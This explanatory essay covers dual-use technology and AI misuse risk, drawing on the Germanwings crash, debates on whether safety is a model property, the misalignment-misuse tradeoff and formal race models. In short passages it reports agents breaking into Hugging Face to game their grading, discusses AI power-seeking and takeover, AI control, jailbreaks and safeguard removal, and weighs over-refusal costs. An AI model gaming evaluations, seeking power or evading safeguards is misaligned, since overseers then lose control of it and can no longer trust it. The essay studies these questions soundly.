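# Human motives, competition and misuse in dual-use technology, and how AI safety plans account for them

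## Dual use, misuse and the assumption of benign use

A dual-use technology is a technology, material or body of knowledge that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Industrial ammonia can be made into fertiliser or explosives, and pattern-recognition software can find cancer cells in a tissue sample or targets on a battlefield. Nuclear engineering, microbiology, chemistry and artificial intelligence (AI) are all dual-use, and in each field people have looked for ways to keep the benefits while limiting the damage. Some of that work is technical, such as building locks, filters, tests and alarms. The rest concerns people, because how a technology is used depends on what its holders want, whom they compete with and what their institutions reward.

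### Two senses of dual use

The term "dual use" began in export control as a name for civilian goods that an army could also use. A 2021 European Union regulation keeps that meaning, defining dual-use items as goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, including anything that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In research ethics, the term applies more broadly to items that can do either good or harm. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, compares these definitions and finds the legal one the most precise, though it establishes which items count without explaining what they have in common.

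The two senses often classify the same use differently. A radar that warns a town of incoming missiles is military but protects people, while a fraudster who clones a voice to empty a pensioner's account does harm with civilian technology. The wider sense suits questions about safety better, but it covers nearly everything, since a determined person can hurt someone with an ordinary household appliance.

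Scholars therefore disagree about the source of the danger. Determinists locate it in the properties of the object, intentionalists in the aims of whoever holds it, and social contextualists in the setting in which people use it. Hähnel sides mainly with the contextualists but borrows from the other two camps, which seems right. States license work on dangerous viruses but not coffee machines, which intentions alone cannot explain. The same virus sample is also safer in one laboratory than in another, so its properties cannot be the whole explanation either. Controls on objects also do little to contain tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing, because it moves with the people who have it.

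### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Writers on AI risk commonly sort harm into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm caused by a system behaving in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Misuse is harm caused by a person or organisation deliberately using a technology for a harmful purpose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the person or machine at the last step of a causal chain that is often much longer. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers harm that arises from the incentives and competition around a technology, even if no single actor is at fault.

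Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped turn a crisis among largely defensive states into a general war. The trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them. They acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example shows little more than a possible mechanism. They describe a similar mechanism for AI. If better data analysis let one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war could be fought without any AI weapons.

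The categories matter because they point to different remedies. People who see misuse try to deter the offender or deny them access, while people who see an accident want engineers to be more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take a structural view, which starts from the idea that in many situations changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk roughly the same, much as the steepness of a slope explains an avalanche better than whatever set it off. Incentives can also lie behind what looks like a simple accident, as with the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018. The weakness of the structural view is that people can find an incentive behind almost anything after it happens. A fair test is whether a different person in the same position would probably have done the same.

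### Engineering against chance and against an opponent

Engineers make a related distinction between safety and security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm. The distinction affects how risk is calculated. If a safety engineer installs two independent pumps that each fail on one day in a thousand, both should fail together on about one day in a million. That estimate doesn't apply to sabotage, because a saboteur can deliberately disable both pumps on the same day.

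Security engineers begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, why, with what resources and by what route. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent or limit harm, and it may work well under one threat model but do nothing under another. The threat model for a new tool must also include an estimate of uplift, which is how much the tool improves a person's ability to do a task compared with the best alternative without it. If 20 novices in 100 could finish a task with a search engine and 30 could finish it with a chatbot, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The corresponding idea for a whole release is marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing technology already allows.

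Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its designers or users want. It addresses the risk that a system has the wrong aims, but leaves open whether its designers and users have good ones. A system that faithfully serves its user will also help a user who wants to poison someone, unless its designers have set limits, and then much depends on the limits they choose. Researchers use the term "sociotechnical system" for a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it, and some argue that safety is not a property of an AI model at all.

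### Four parties

What happens with an AI system depends largely on its users, the developer's staff and owners, rival developers, and governments. A safety plan assumes something about each of them, even if the assumption is unwritten. The benign-use assumption is that those who hold or influence a technology will not use it to do harm.

The usual assumption about users is that most are honest and that the dishonest ones are too few or too unskilled to do great damage. The assumption about staff and owners is that no engineer will sell a copy of the model and no executive will waive a test to meet a launch date or use the system for private ends. Rivals also matter, even though they may never use the product, because a company that delays a release for safety assumes that a less careful competitor will not overtake it.

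Governments can regulate a technology, but they can also commandeer it for surveillance or war. Good intentions may not prevent this. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an operational advantage. Two governments could both sincerely hold that position and still build the weapons if each misjudged the other.

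Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, publish policies called safety frameworks, which specify the tests and safeguards that particular capabilities trigger. No such policy can treat all four parties as opponents, because somebody has to operate the safeguards. It is therefore useful to know whom a plan's authors chose to trust and whether they checked. Aviation has an unusually well-documented case in which the planners did not check enough.

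### The cockpit door

After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, American officials, aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants agreed that cockpit doors needed immediate strengthening. They considered the risk that stronger doors might pose to ordinary safety and judged it small compared with the danger of intruders. International rules then required that the door withstand small-arms fire, grenade fragments and forced entry, and that the pilots be able to lock it from either seat. This history comes from BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the French air accident investigators' final report on Germanwings flight 9525.

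On that aircraft, an Airbus A320, a crew member who wanted to enter the cockpit typed a code on a keypad. A buzzer sounded, and the pilots checked a camera picture and unlocked the door with a switch. In case the pilots had lost consciousness, there was also an emergency code. It sounded the buzzer for 15 seconds and, if nobody inside reacted, unlocked the door for five seconds. A pilot who did react could move the switch to "lock", which overrode the request and disabled the keypad for five minutes. This override makes sense if the person at the keypad might be a hijacker, but it also lets anyone inside the cockpit keep the crew out.

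On 24 March 2015, the captain of a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. About half a minute later the co-pilot, now alone, set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He kept the door locked and did not answer calls from air traffic controllers or the cabin. The voice recorder picked up knocking and then violent blows on the door. Ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft struck a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

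The designers and regulators had guarded against people in the cabin, in effect the airline's users, and had trusted its staff. BEA found that they had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit, either when the rules were new or when regulators later refined them. Evidence of such a threat existed. BEA listed 12 events since 1980 in which a crew member had deliberately endangered the aircraft, might have done so, or had suffered a mental disturbance that affected the flight. In 1994 the captain of a Royal Air Maroc flight steered it into the ground, killing 44 people. In November 2013, sixteen months before the Germanwings crash, a Mozambican airliner came down in Namibia after its captain was left alone in the cockpit, while somebody knocked repeatedly on the door.

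Trust in the crew depended in turn on the assumption that pilots would be candid about their health. European rules require pilots whose health declines between medical examinations to consult an aviation doctor. The co-pilot had severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and he fell ill again in December 2014. Two weeks before the crash, a physician diagnosed a possible psychosis. The co-pilot told neither an aviation doctor nor his employer. His own doctors did not inform any authority, and doctors who breach confidentiality can face up to a year in prison under German law.

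The BEA thought the illness had probably impaired the pilot's judgement, but it also pointed to the financial loss he faced if he disclosed it. He had borrowed about 41,000 euros for his training. If he lost his licence, his insurance would have paid a single sum of about 59,000 euros and nothing for lost income. The case counts as misuse because the last step was one man's deliberate act. Some of the earlier steps were structural, because the system relied on pilots to disclose illness but penalised them for doing so. Most pilots in that position would not have crashed an aircraft, though a fair number might have kept quiet about their illness.

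Regulators also made an error like the one with the two pumps. They accept some risk that a pilot becomes incapacitated, because a second pilot can take over. BEA observed that this reasoning fails when the second pilot is outside the cockpit or when the first is acting deliberately. It suggested that the acceptable risk for mental disorders of this sort should be at least a hundred times lower.

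Three days after the crash, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. US airlines already did this, and Lufthansa, the owner of Germanwings, dismissed the idea but reversed its position within a day, as Fortune (2015) reported. A flight attendant in the cockpit can open the door to a pilot who is locked out, and having company may discourage a suicidal act. BEA expected the measure to make such an act harder but not impossible, since the presence of a second pilot had failed to prevent some earlier crashes. It also considered fingerprint readers, a key for the departing pilot and a door placed behind the lavatory, but recommended none of them because each would weaken the defence against hijackers or add cost for little gain in security. Most of its recommendations were for closer follow-up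 of pilots with a psychiatric history, supervised flying on antidepressants, protection against the financial consequences of a lost licence, and clearer rules for doctors. In 2018 European law added psychological assessments, support programmes and random drug and alcohol tests.

The two-person cockpit rule proved unpopular. In EASA's *Summary of survey results on "Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation"* (2016), 165 of the 268 responses in a weighted sample did not rate the measure effective and appropriate, and 81 did. EASA cautioned that the respondents might not represent the industry. Those who saw new risks most often named a loss of security. EASA then left the decision to each airline, and in April 2017 the German carriers dropped the rule. According to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017), their association argued that the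 rule gave more people access to the cockpit, opened the door more often and kept cabin crew away from passengers in an emergency. Swissinfo's *Swiss airline stops two-person cockpit rule* quotes a statement in which Swiss, a Lufthansa airline, also objected to "more and longer openings" of the door.

The German association supported its case by comparing 1,074 hijackings since 1931 with four pilot suicides. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts events instead of deaths, and because seventy of those years came before the reinforced door, which was meant to make hijacking harder.

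Another drawback of the remedy is that it requires trusting one more person. EASA's *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, a September 2025 study by an outside consortium, notes that cabin crew undergo less rigorous medical checks than pilots and no psychological assessment. It rates the door's negative effect on safety as "high", while accepting its value against intruders, and considers the 2018 rules only a partial answer because they do not change the lock.

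EASA has since returned to recommending two people in the cockpit, still without requiring it, in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), issued in May. It cites experience in the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that adopted the practice voluntarily, as evidence that any risk the practice adds does not outweigh the risk of a pilot being locked out. The stated aim is now to cover a pilot who becomes incapacitated while alone, which mostly concerns accidents. The main defences against a pilot who means harm are still medical screening and, at airlines that choose it, a second person in the cockpit.

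A case history like this can establish that a trusted party did harm, and by what steps, but it gives little idea of how often that happens, since investigators study cases where something has already gone wrong. Arguments and formal models show what follows if people have certain motives, but not whether real people have them. Experiments can isolate a single cause, such as pressure from a superior or the uplift from a tool, though usually with volunteers and low stakes. Records of misuse on deployed AI systems involve real offenders, but only those whom a developer detected and chose to disclose. Developers' safety documents show what a company assumes about the four parties, and very little about whether it is right. Field studies of access restrictions come closest to measuring whether such restrictions prevent harm, but findings about a physical substance may not apply to software that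 anyone can copy.

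## Arguments that technical safety depends on its social setting

The reinforced cockpit door held as designed, but whether it protected the passengers depended on who was behind it. Several writers on AI have argued that technical safety in general depends on people in this way, though they disagree on how much engineers can do about it.

### A technique serves whoever holds it

In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that no technical advance in AI safety is safe in itself. Safety research helps people understand an AI system or make it do what they want. Anyone who obtains a technique gains that ability, and some of these people will have harmful aims, while others will be careless or in a hurry. The effect of an advance therefore depends on who uses it and how, and researchers need some idea of both to tell whether their work helps.

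Critch's examples are more about developers than criminals. An AI that obeys its user can help a team write code for unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do virtually any intellectual work at least as well as people. Interpretability research, which tries to understand what happens inside a model, also helps companies build their products faster and may intensify a race between them. A truthful model gives accurate answers to people with dangerous projects. Critch held that safety advances almost always bring powerful AI closer, because when a method makes systems follow instructions, companies soon use it to ship products. He did not think this was always harmful. An earlier arrival could be safer, because AGI that came late might have a large surplus of computing power to exploit all at once.

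The claim is hard to deny in this form, but it is true of almost any tool and gives little guidance on which research to support. Critch admitted that he had no simple method and advised only thinking through how particular people would use the work.

Some of the disagreement is about words. One reader replied to Critch that if a user orders an aligned system to do something catastrophic and it complies, then alignment has succeeded and something else has gone wrong. By that definition, Critch has found no fault in alignment research. Common usage doesn't settle the question, since *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus even on which research topics count as AI safety. But the compliant system is still dangerous under the narrower definition, and the problem becomes the choice of user, which Critch wanted researchers to examine.

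A more substantial reply is that alignment work can help on average even when nobody knows who will apply it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a line of research cuts the chance of a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong aims from 10 per cent to 6, but raises the chance of one caused by misuse from 3 per cent to 5. If the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen, the total risk falls from 13 per cent to 11, and the research is worth doing. If the risk of misuse rises to 8 per cent instead, the total rises to 14. People who think that hardly any human misuse could be as bad as a superhuman system out of control will expect the research to do more good than harm. They may be right, but the figure for misuse is a forecast about users, companies and governments, so the reply relies on a rough social model of the kind Critch asked for.

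This argument might not apply to systems that learn human values. Such a system would study people to work out what they value and adopt the result as its goal, instead of obeying its operator. If evolution fixed most human values, so that they are much the same everywhere, the system might end up with nearly the same goal whoever built it. The reader who raised this possibility called its assumptions strong, and agreed that an alignment technique would in general have different results in North Korea and in North America. The social setting also affects whether anyone builds such a system, because companies and governments have little reason to want one that may overrule its owner.

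Another reader proposed an exception for research that exposes danger, such as BadLlama, a demonstration aimed at the safeguards on Meta's Llama models. Publishing such work can warn officials and the public. But a company that kept the method to itself could use it to get around the same safeguards, so the benefit comes from the decision to publish, and the example supports Critch's argument. Some technical researchers accept at least part of his conclusion. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a Windows on Theory blog post mainly about technical safeguards, grants that technical means alone cannot deal with mass surveillance or with AI that strengthens authoritarian governments.

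### The missing context of a request

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus on the information a model has when somebody uses it. Their main example in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) is phishing, in which a fraudster's email tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the recipient should click a link. The harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the fraudster need not show to the model that writes the email.

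Whether an output does harm often depends on what people do with it, and a user can keep that information from the model. The model must therefore either refuse a whole class of requests, including the legitimate ones, or help some of the people who mean harm. For example, refusing to write phishing emails would mean refusing to write ordinary emails, including marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

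They find the same pattern in biology and propaganda. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about general laboratory work. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. This can be more effective than lying. They cite research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

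None of these cases involves a jailbreak, which is a request worded to get past a model's training to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers could in principle fix jailbreaks. But a model that refused every request that broke its rules would still write the deadline email, because nothing in that request breaks a rule.

They allow a few exceptions. One is AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so developers should train models to refuse to produce it. Another is copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They also say that the argument is weaker for accidents, bias and attacks on the model itself, and that studying models makes sense where people rely too heavily on flawed legal or medical advice.

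Narayanan and Kapoor's essay first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to its rule. They corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They now say the rule applies to these images too, but that a blanket refusal does less damage to the product. A developer can refuse to generate any nude images and still have a useful product, whereas refusing to write any emails would make it useless.

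This amounts to a test that a developer could apply to any class of request. Let *p* be the share of requests in the class that lead to harm, *H* the harm prevented by refusing one of those requests, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing one legitimate request. Refusing the whole class makes sense when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. For emails, *p* is tiny and the total lost benefit soon becomes large. For a detailed nerve agent recipe, *H* could be so large that a blanket refusal is justified even if most of those who ask are students. *H* also shrinks if the user can easily get the same help elsewhere, which is the idea behind marginal risk. Missing context therefore means that refusals sacrifice legitimate benefits, but the argument does not supply the figures needed to judge whether that loss is too great.

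Cullen O'Keefe (2024) similarly argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or its setting, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. One commenter on AI Snake Oil objected that the essay confuses two claims: that a model's properties are not enough to ensure safety, and that they cannot pose a safety problem. There is a good case for the first claim, but the second is false if a model may do something malicious that no user requested. The missing-context argument doesn't apply to that danger, because there is no user's purpose to conceal. Another commenter noted that a model trained for one job, such as answering a bank's customers, has some context from its training.

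Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the belief in safe models persists because people have motives for holding it. If safety were a property of the model, companies could certify a product before release, researchers could apply the methods they already have, and courts could hold a company liable when its guarantee failed. Incentives also affect red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A developer gains from finding a flaw it can repair, but much less from proof that criminals can use its product in a way it cannot prevent, because it would then have to release the product despite knowing this or hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outside parties to lead these tests, although they warn that the outsiders' funders have interests too.

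### When the model has more of the context

The 2024 phishing argument was based on a chatbot that receives a request and returns text. Many models now work as agents, which use files, web browsers and other tools to carry out tasks in many steps. An agent running a whole phishing campaign for a fraudster would collect the targets' personal details, write the emails and handle the stolen passwords. It would have information about the combination of steps that makes the campaign criminal, so the premise that the model lacks this information would fail.

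In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that an attacker can give a model one innocent-looking step at a time and use a separate program to combine the steps. They also rejected the proposal to give models much more information about users so that the models could judge intent, because it would violate the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs, and would create a store of personal data that thieves could target.

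The objection about privilege is persuasive against a chatbot that demands a user's private history before it will write a letter. It is weaker against an agent that the user has already given files and passwords for its work. A skilled attacker can still split the job into separate steps, though this takes more time and is less convenient. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that alignment can create friction for casual offenders. The value of that friction depends on how many offenders are casual. A user may also mislead the agent by planting false documents that make a break-in look like an authorised security test.

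Account history also helps defenders find misuse after it happens. In a footnote to the AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that this is easier than refusing misuse at the time, because an analyst can look at hundreds of queries from one account instead of a single request, and may be able to match them to an attack that has already happened. A developer can do this only for a model it runs on its own computers. Once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer has no record of how that copy is used. Whether defenders have this context therefore depends partly on how a company chooses to release its model.

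Agents can also be targets of fraud. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models as email agents under 10 sets of standing instructions, in 220,000 trials. Under some instructions, a single model let through less than 1 per cent of phishing attempts, but its rate varied greatly with the wording. A buyer would have learned little about the risk from a certificate that covered only the model. This is good evidence that safety depends on the whole system, though the study concerns protecting an honest user and does not measure how often agents help dishonest ones.

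Kapoor and Narayanan have since put more weight on the balance between attackers and defenders. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they note that an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for the slow changes that a company or hospital must make to adopt it. They concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They prefer to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as security testing for hospitals and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They add that governments have been bad at providing this resilience. Moving defences outside the model therefore replaces an assumption about how users will behave with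 one about how well public institutions will perform, which may be no safer.

Events in 2026 also drew attention to harm that no user intended. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses an evaluation in which hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. The agents' own behaviour was part of the problem. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) calls alignment "only one part" of a broad portfolio of defences and says that resilience, the most neglected part, must become central. This is more moderate than the title of the 2024 essay, though that essay also denied that aligning models was useless.

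Critics of this position mostly dispute a different part of it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from a forecasting group, disputes that people can control advanced AI adequately without aligning it. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become able to defeat outside defences designed for weaker systems. It also thinks that the least cautious adopters set the pace. Its example is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after its developer released an untested update in 2025. If the group is right about speed, downstream institutions will have too little time to prepare. That would be a reason to do more work on the model, but the model would still not have access to the fraudster's web page. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds much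 of the case against model-centred governance compelling but declines to settle the debate.

### Control and the controller

If technical work makes very capable systems controllable, the controller's intentions matter more. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) presents this as a dilemma about AGI. A system with the wrong goals might seize power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Alignment is meant to prevent this, but a system that reliably pursues its controllers' goals gives that power to them, and they may be reckless or malicious. Alignment would also make the system more useful to a would-be dictator, who could not trust a misaligned one to carry out a long plan.

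The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that people with a near-monopoly on fully aligned AGI, which Friederich defined as AGI that tries to do whatever its operators want, might have far more power than any existing technology confers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take this danger seriously but deny that it follows from the definition, arguing that it depends on whom the system serves. Everyone else is exposed if the system's goals reflect those of one company's owners, but nobody is left to exploit if they reflect the interests of every being whose interests count morally. A tradeoff between misalignment and misuse is therefore likely in some circumstances and absent in others, and logic alone is not enough to tell which will hold.

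The inclusive target, a system that serves everyone, is a counterexample to the claim of necessity, but it offers limited reassurance. People's interests conflict, so such a system needs a rule for weighing them, and whoever writes that rule has some of the power that the target was supposed to spread.

It also matters whether a system's goals change when its controllers' goals do. A statically aligned system has goals that match what its controllers want now, while a dynamically aligned system's goals keep matching when its controllers change their minds. Imagine a government that builds a system to run the electricity grid fairly and later orders it to cut off a city that voted for the opposition. A dynamically aligned system would comply. A statically aligned one would keep to its original aim, which protects the city, but it would also do so if a later government had a good reason to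 change the policy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore associate dynamic alignment with a higher risk of misuse and static alignment with a higher risk of drifting into misalignment. They leave open which kind current training produces. Training a model to follow instructions seems to produce dynamic alignment, while training it on a fixed set of human preferences seems to produce static alignment.

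Critics have also questioned whether misaligned AGI would seek power at all. One objection is that extreme power has drawbacks and, for most goals, is little more useful than moderate power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the drawbacks would be small for a vastly superior system, and that a system with an open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure, could always use more resources. They concede that systems with limited goals, or with a collection of habits and no single overall aim, may be less dangerous. If the critics are right, alignment is less urgently needed to prevent takeover, but a malicious controller would still be dangerous.

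### How particular techniques fare

Most developers align models by training them on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer uses those predictions to adjust the original model. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human judgement with an AI's. The usual aim is a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more useful to poisoners as well as pharmacists, and that only training for harmlessness counteracts this. A small amount of inexpensive further training can remove the effects of the harmlessness training. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI acknowledged that their method could make pernicious systems easier to train.

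Representation engineering alters the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a concept such as honesty. The same procedure can make the model more honest or more deceptive. Corrigibility, a system's acceptance of outside correction, has a similar weakness, because a person who can correct a system can also redirect it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung view robustness research more favourably. It aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile, without choosing what that behaviour should be, so it could block jailbreaks without giving anyone finer control over the system. However, they note that a perfectly robust system would be hard to redirect if its original goals were bad. They also see promise in AI control, a set of measures for limiting the damage a system can do even if it tries to subvert them, though they expect it to be difficult to implement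 without other drawbacks.

People's access to a model determines which techniques they can exploit. Any user can attempt a jailbreak, but further training requires permission to adjust the model, and representation engineering requires access to its internal activity. Publishing the weights makes all three techniques available to everyone. Anyone who steals the weights gains much the same powers as the developer.

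In 2025, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judged that no company had prevented misuse by its users, and they saw no solution to jailbreaks in sight. That judgment now looks too sweeping. In July 2026, testers attacked four leading models under identical conditions. They broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than 300 dollars each but failed to break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Passing one test does not make a model secure, but the gap between the companies suggests that the weakness depended partly on how much effort each developer had made.

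Making a model more resistant to misuse by users does less to prevent misuse by its designers, who can retrain it at will. If a chief executive wanted help seizing power and the company's public model refused, the executive would need a version without the refusal training. Colleagues could guard access to that version, but this human safeguard would fail if they were loyal to the executive or if a government compelled them to cooperate. An agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse might also refuse its designers, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that many customers want an assistant that resists their instructions.

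Their argument is more decisive about the danger than about what researchers should do next. They compare aligned systems with systems that nobody can direct, and by that comparison alignment clearly makes misuse easier. But developers can already direct their models well enough to sell them, so what matters now is how much the next improvement changes the risks of misuse and takeover. Work that prevents rare but disastrous failures in an already obedient system might reduce the risk of takeover a good deal and help a malicious owner very little. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not recommend abandoning alignment, but propose that papers on alignment include a short assessment of misuse and that safety tests cover misuse by designers and thieves as well as by users.

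### Measures that might reduce both risks

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect social measures to avoid the tradeoff between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse more often than technical ones do. They call measures that avoid it "uniform improvements". Their main example is slowing or preventing an AI race. Companies or states that fear losing may skip tests, which makes them more likely to release a system that has the wrong goals or that criminals can easily exploit. More time would let developers improve safeguards against both problems and let regulators catch up. The same reasoning applies to independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm and checks on customers' identities.

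This is plausible for many measures but not guaranteed for slowing the race itself, because somebody has to enforce the slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that keeping powerful AI in few hands might help contain a superintelligence but would worsen the concentration of power. A year later they argued that strict enforcement would require governments to license models and restrict those with published weights, and that these powers would probably grow. If a slowdown left one government or company in control of the only advanced systems, it could reduce accidents but give that controller more opportunity to misuse them. An agreement among rivals that outsiders could inspect would carry less of that risk. Whether rivals could reach one depends on their incentives, which researchers study more precisely with formal models of competition.

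Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that publishing a model's weights gives more people the means to misuse it and makes aligned deployment harder to ensure, but also helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few companies from holding all the power. People disagree about release partly because they fear different actors. Those who mainly fear criminals will tend to favour secrecy, while those who mainly fear governments or corporate owners will tend to favour release.

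They also think that social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden takeover. Once someone has released a system that is able and determined to overpower humanity, by assumption no institution can stop it. But people decide whether to build and release that system, so a takeover would also have social causes. A gradual loss of control, in which competing organisations hand over one decision after another to AI systems, would depend on institutions throughout.

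### From possibility to likelihood

Refuting a universal claim takes only one counterexample, which argument can supply without a survey or an experiment. A technique that could serve a tyrant shows that technical safety work is not beneficial under all conditions, and a harmless-looking email requested for a harmful purpose shows that a model cannot detect every misuse from the request. If we can conceive of one system that serves everyone's interests, then alignment need not lead to misuse.

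Deciding what to build or permit requires estimates of how people and institutions will behave. The value of a model's refusal depends on how many users intend harm, how skilled they are and how easily they can get help elsewhere. The case for defences outside the model depends on whether email filters, laboratories and public agencies can improve as quickly as attackers do. Trust in a developer depends on whether its staff will keep a safeguard when a manager, a competitor or a government wants it gone, and the case for slowing a race depends on whether competition makes developers less careful. Two people could accept every valid step in the arguments above and still support opposite policies because their estimates differ.

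## Models of competition between developers

Formal models of AI races generously assume that developers don't want to hurt anybody and would themselves be worse off after a disaster. They show how such developers can still choose a high risk of disaster, which is the kind of harm that Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structural. The models identify conditions under which developers gain from being careless, but they don't measure how careful any actual company is.

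### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

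A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0, the team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second also has a high *e*, even if it does not hate its rival.

Suppose two teams each know both teams' capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore does better by overtaking if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

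The leader can thus take precautions up to Δ/*e* without giving its rival a reason to overtake it. It would lose the race if it took more and add risk for no benefit if it took fewer, so it sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

If the leader has an advantage of 0.2 and enmity is low (*e* = 0.25), it chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. The second team could overtake with a safety level of about 0.6, but letting the leader win is worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 to it, so it has no reason to try. With *e* = 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. The teams' skills and the technology are the same in both cases, so the risk is higher only because the teams mind losing more.

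Sharing the prize is one way to make losing less painful. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a pledge by every firm to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. If firms pledge half the prize, and regard the donation as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 has the same effect as an enmity of about 0.63 without the pledge. The leader's safety level in the example above then rises from 0.2 to 0.32. In the model, firms often gain from such a pledge, provided that all their rivals join. This result depends on the pledge being enforced, which the model assumes. A firm that had just won a prize of that size might have the power to obstruct the courts and break its promise.

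### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over many possible races, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling, μ. A high ceiling means that skill matters more than cutting corners. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ = 1:

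| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 20% | 58% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table, partly because the second team in a crowded field is usually close behind the first. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With μ = 3 and an enmity of 0.25, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 6 per cent to 2 per cent.

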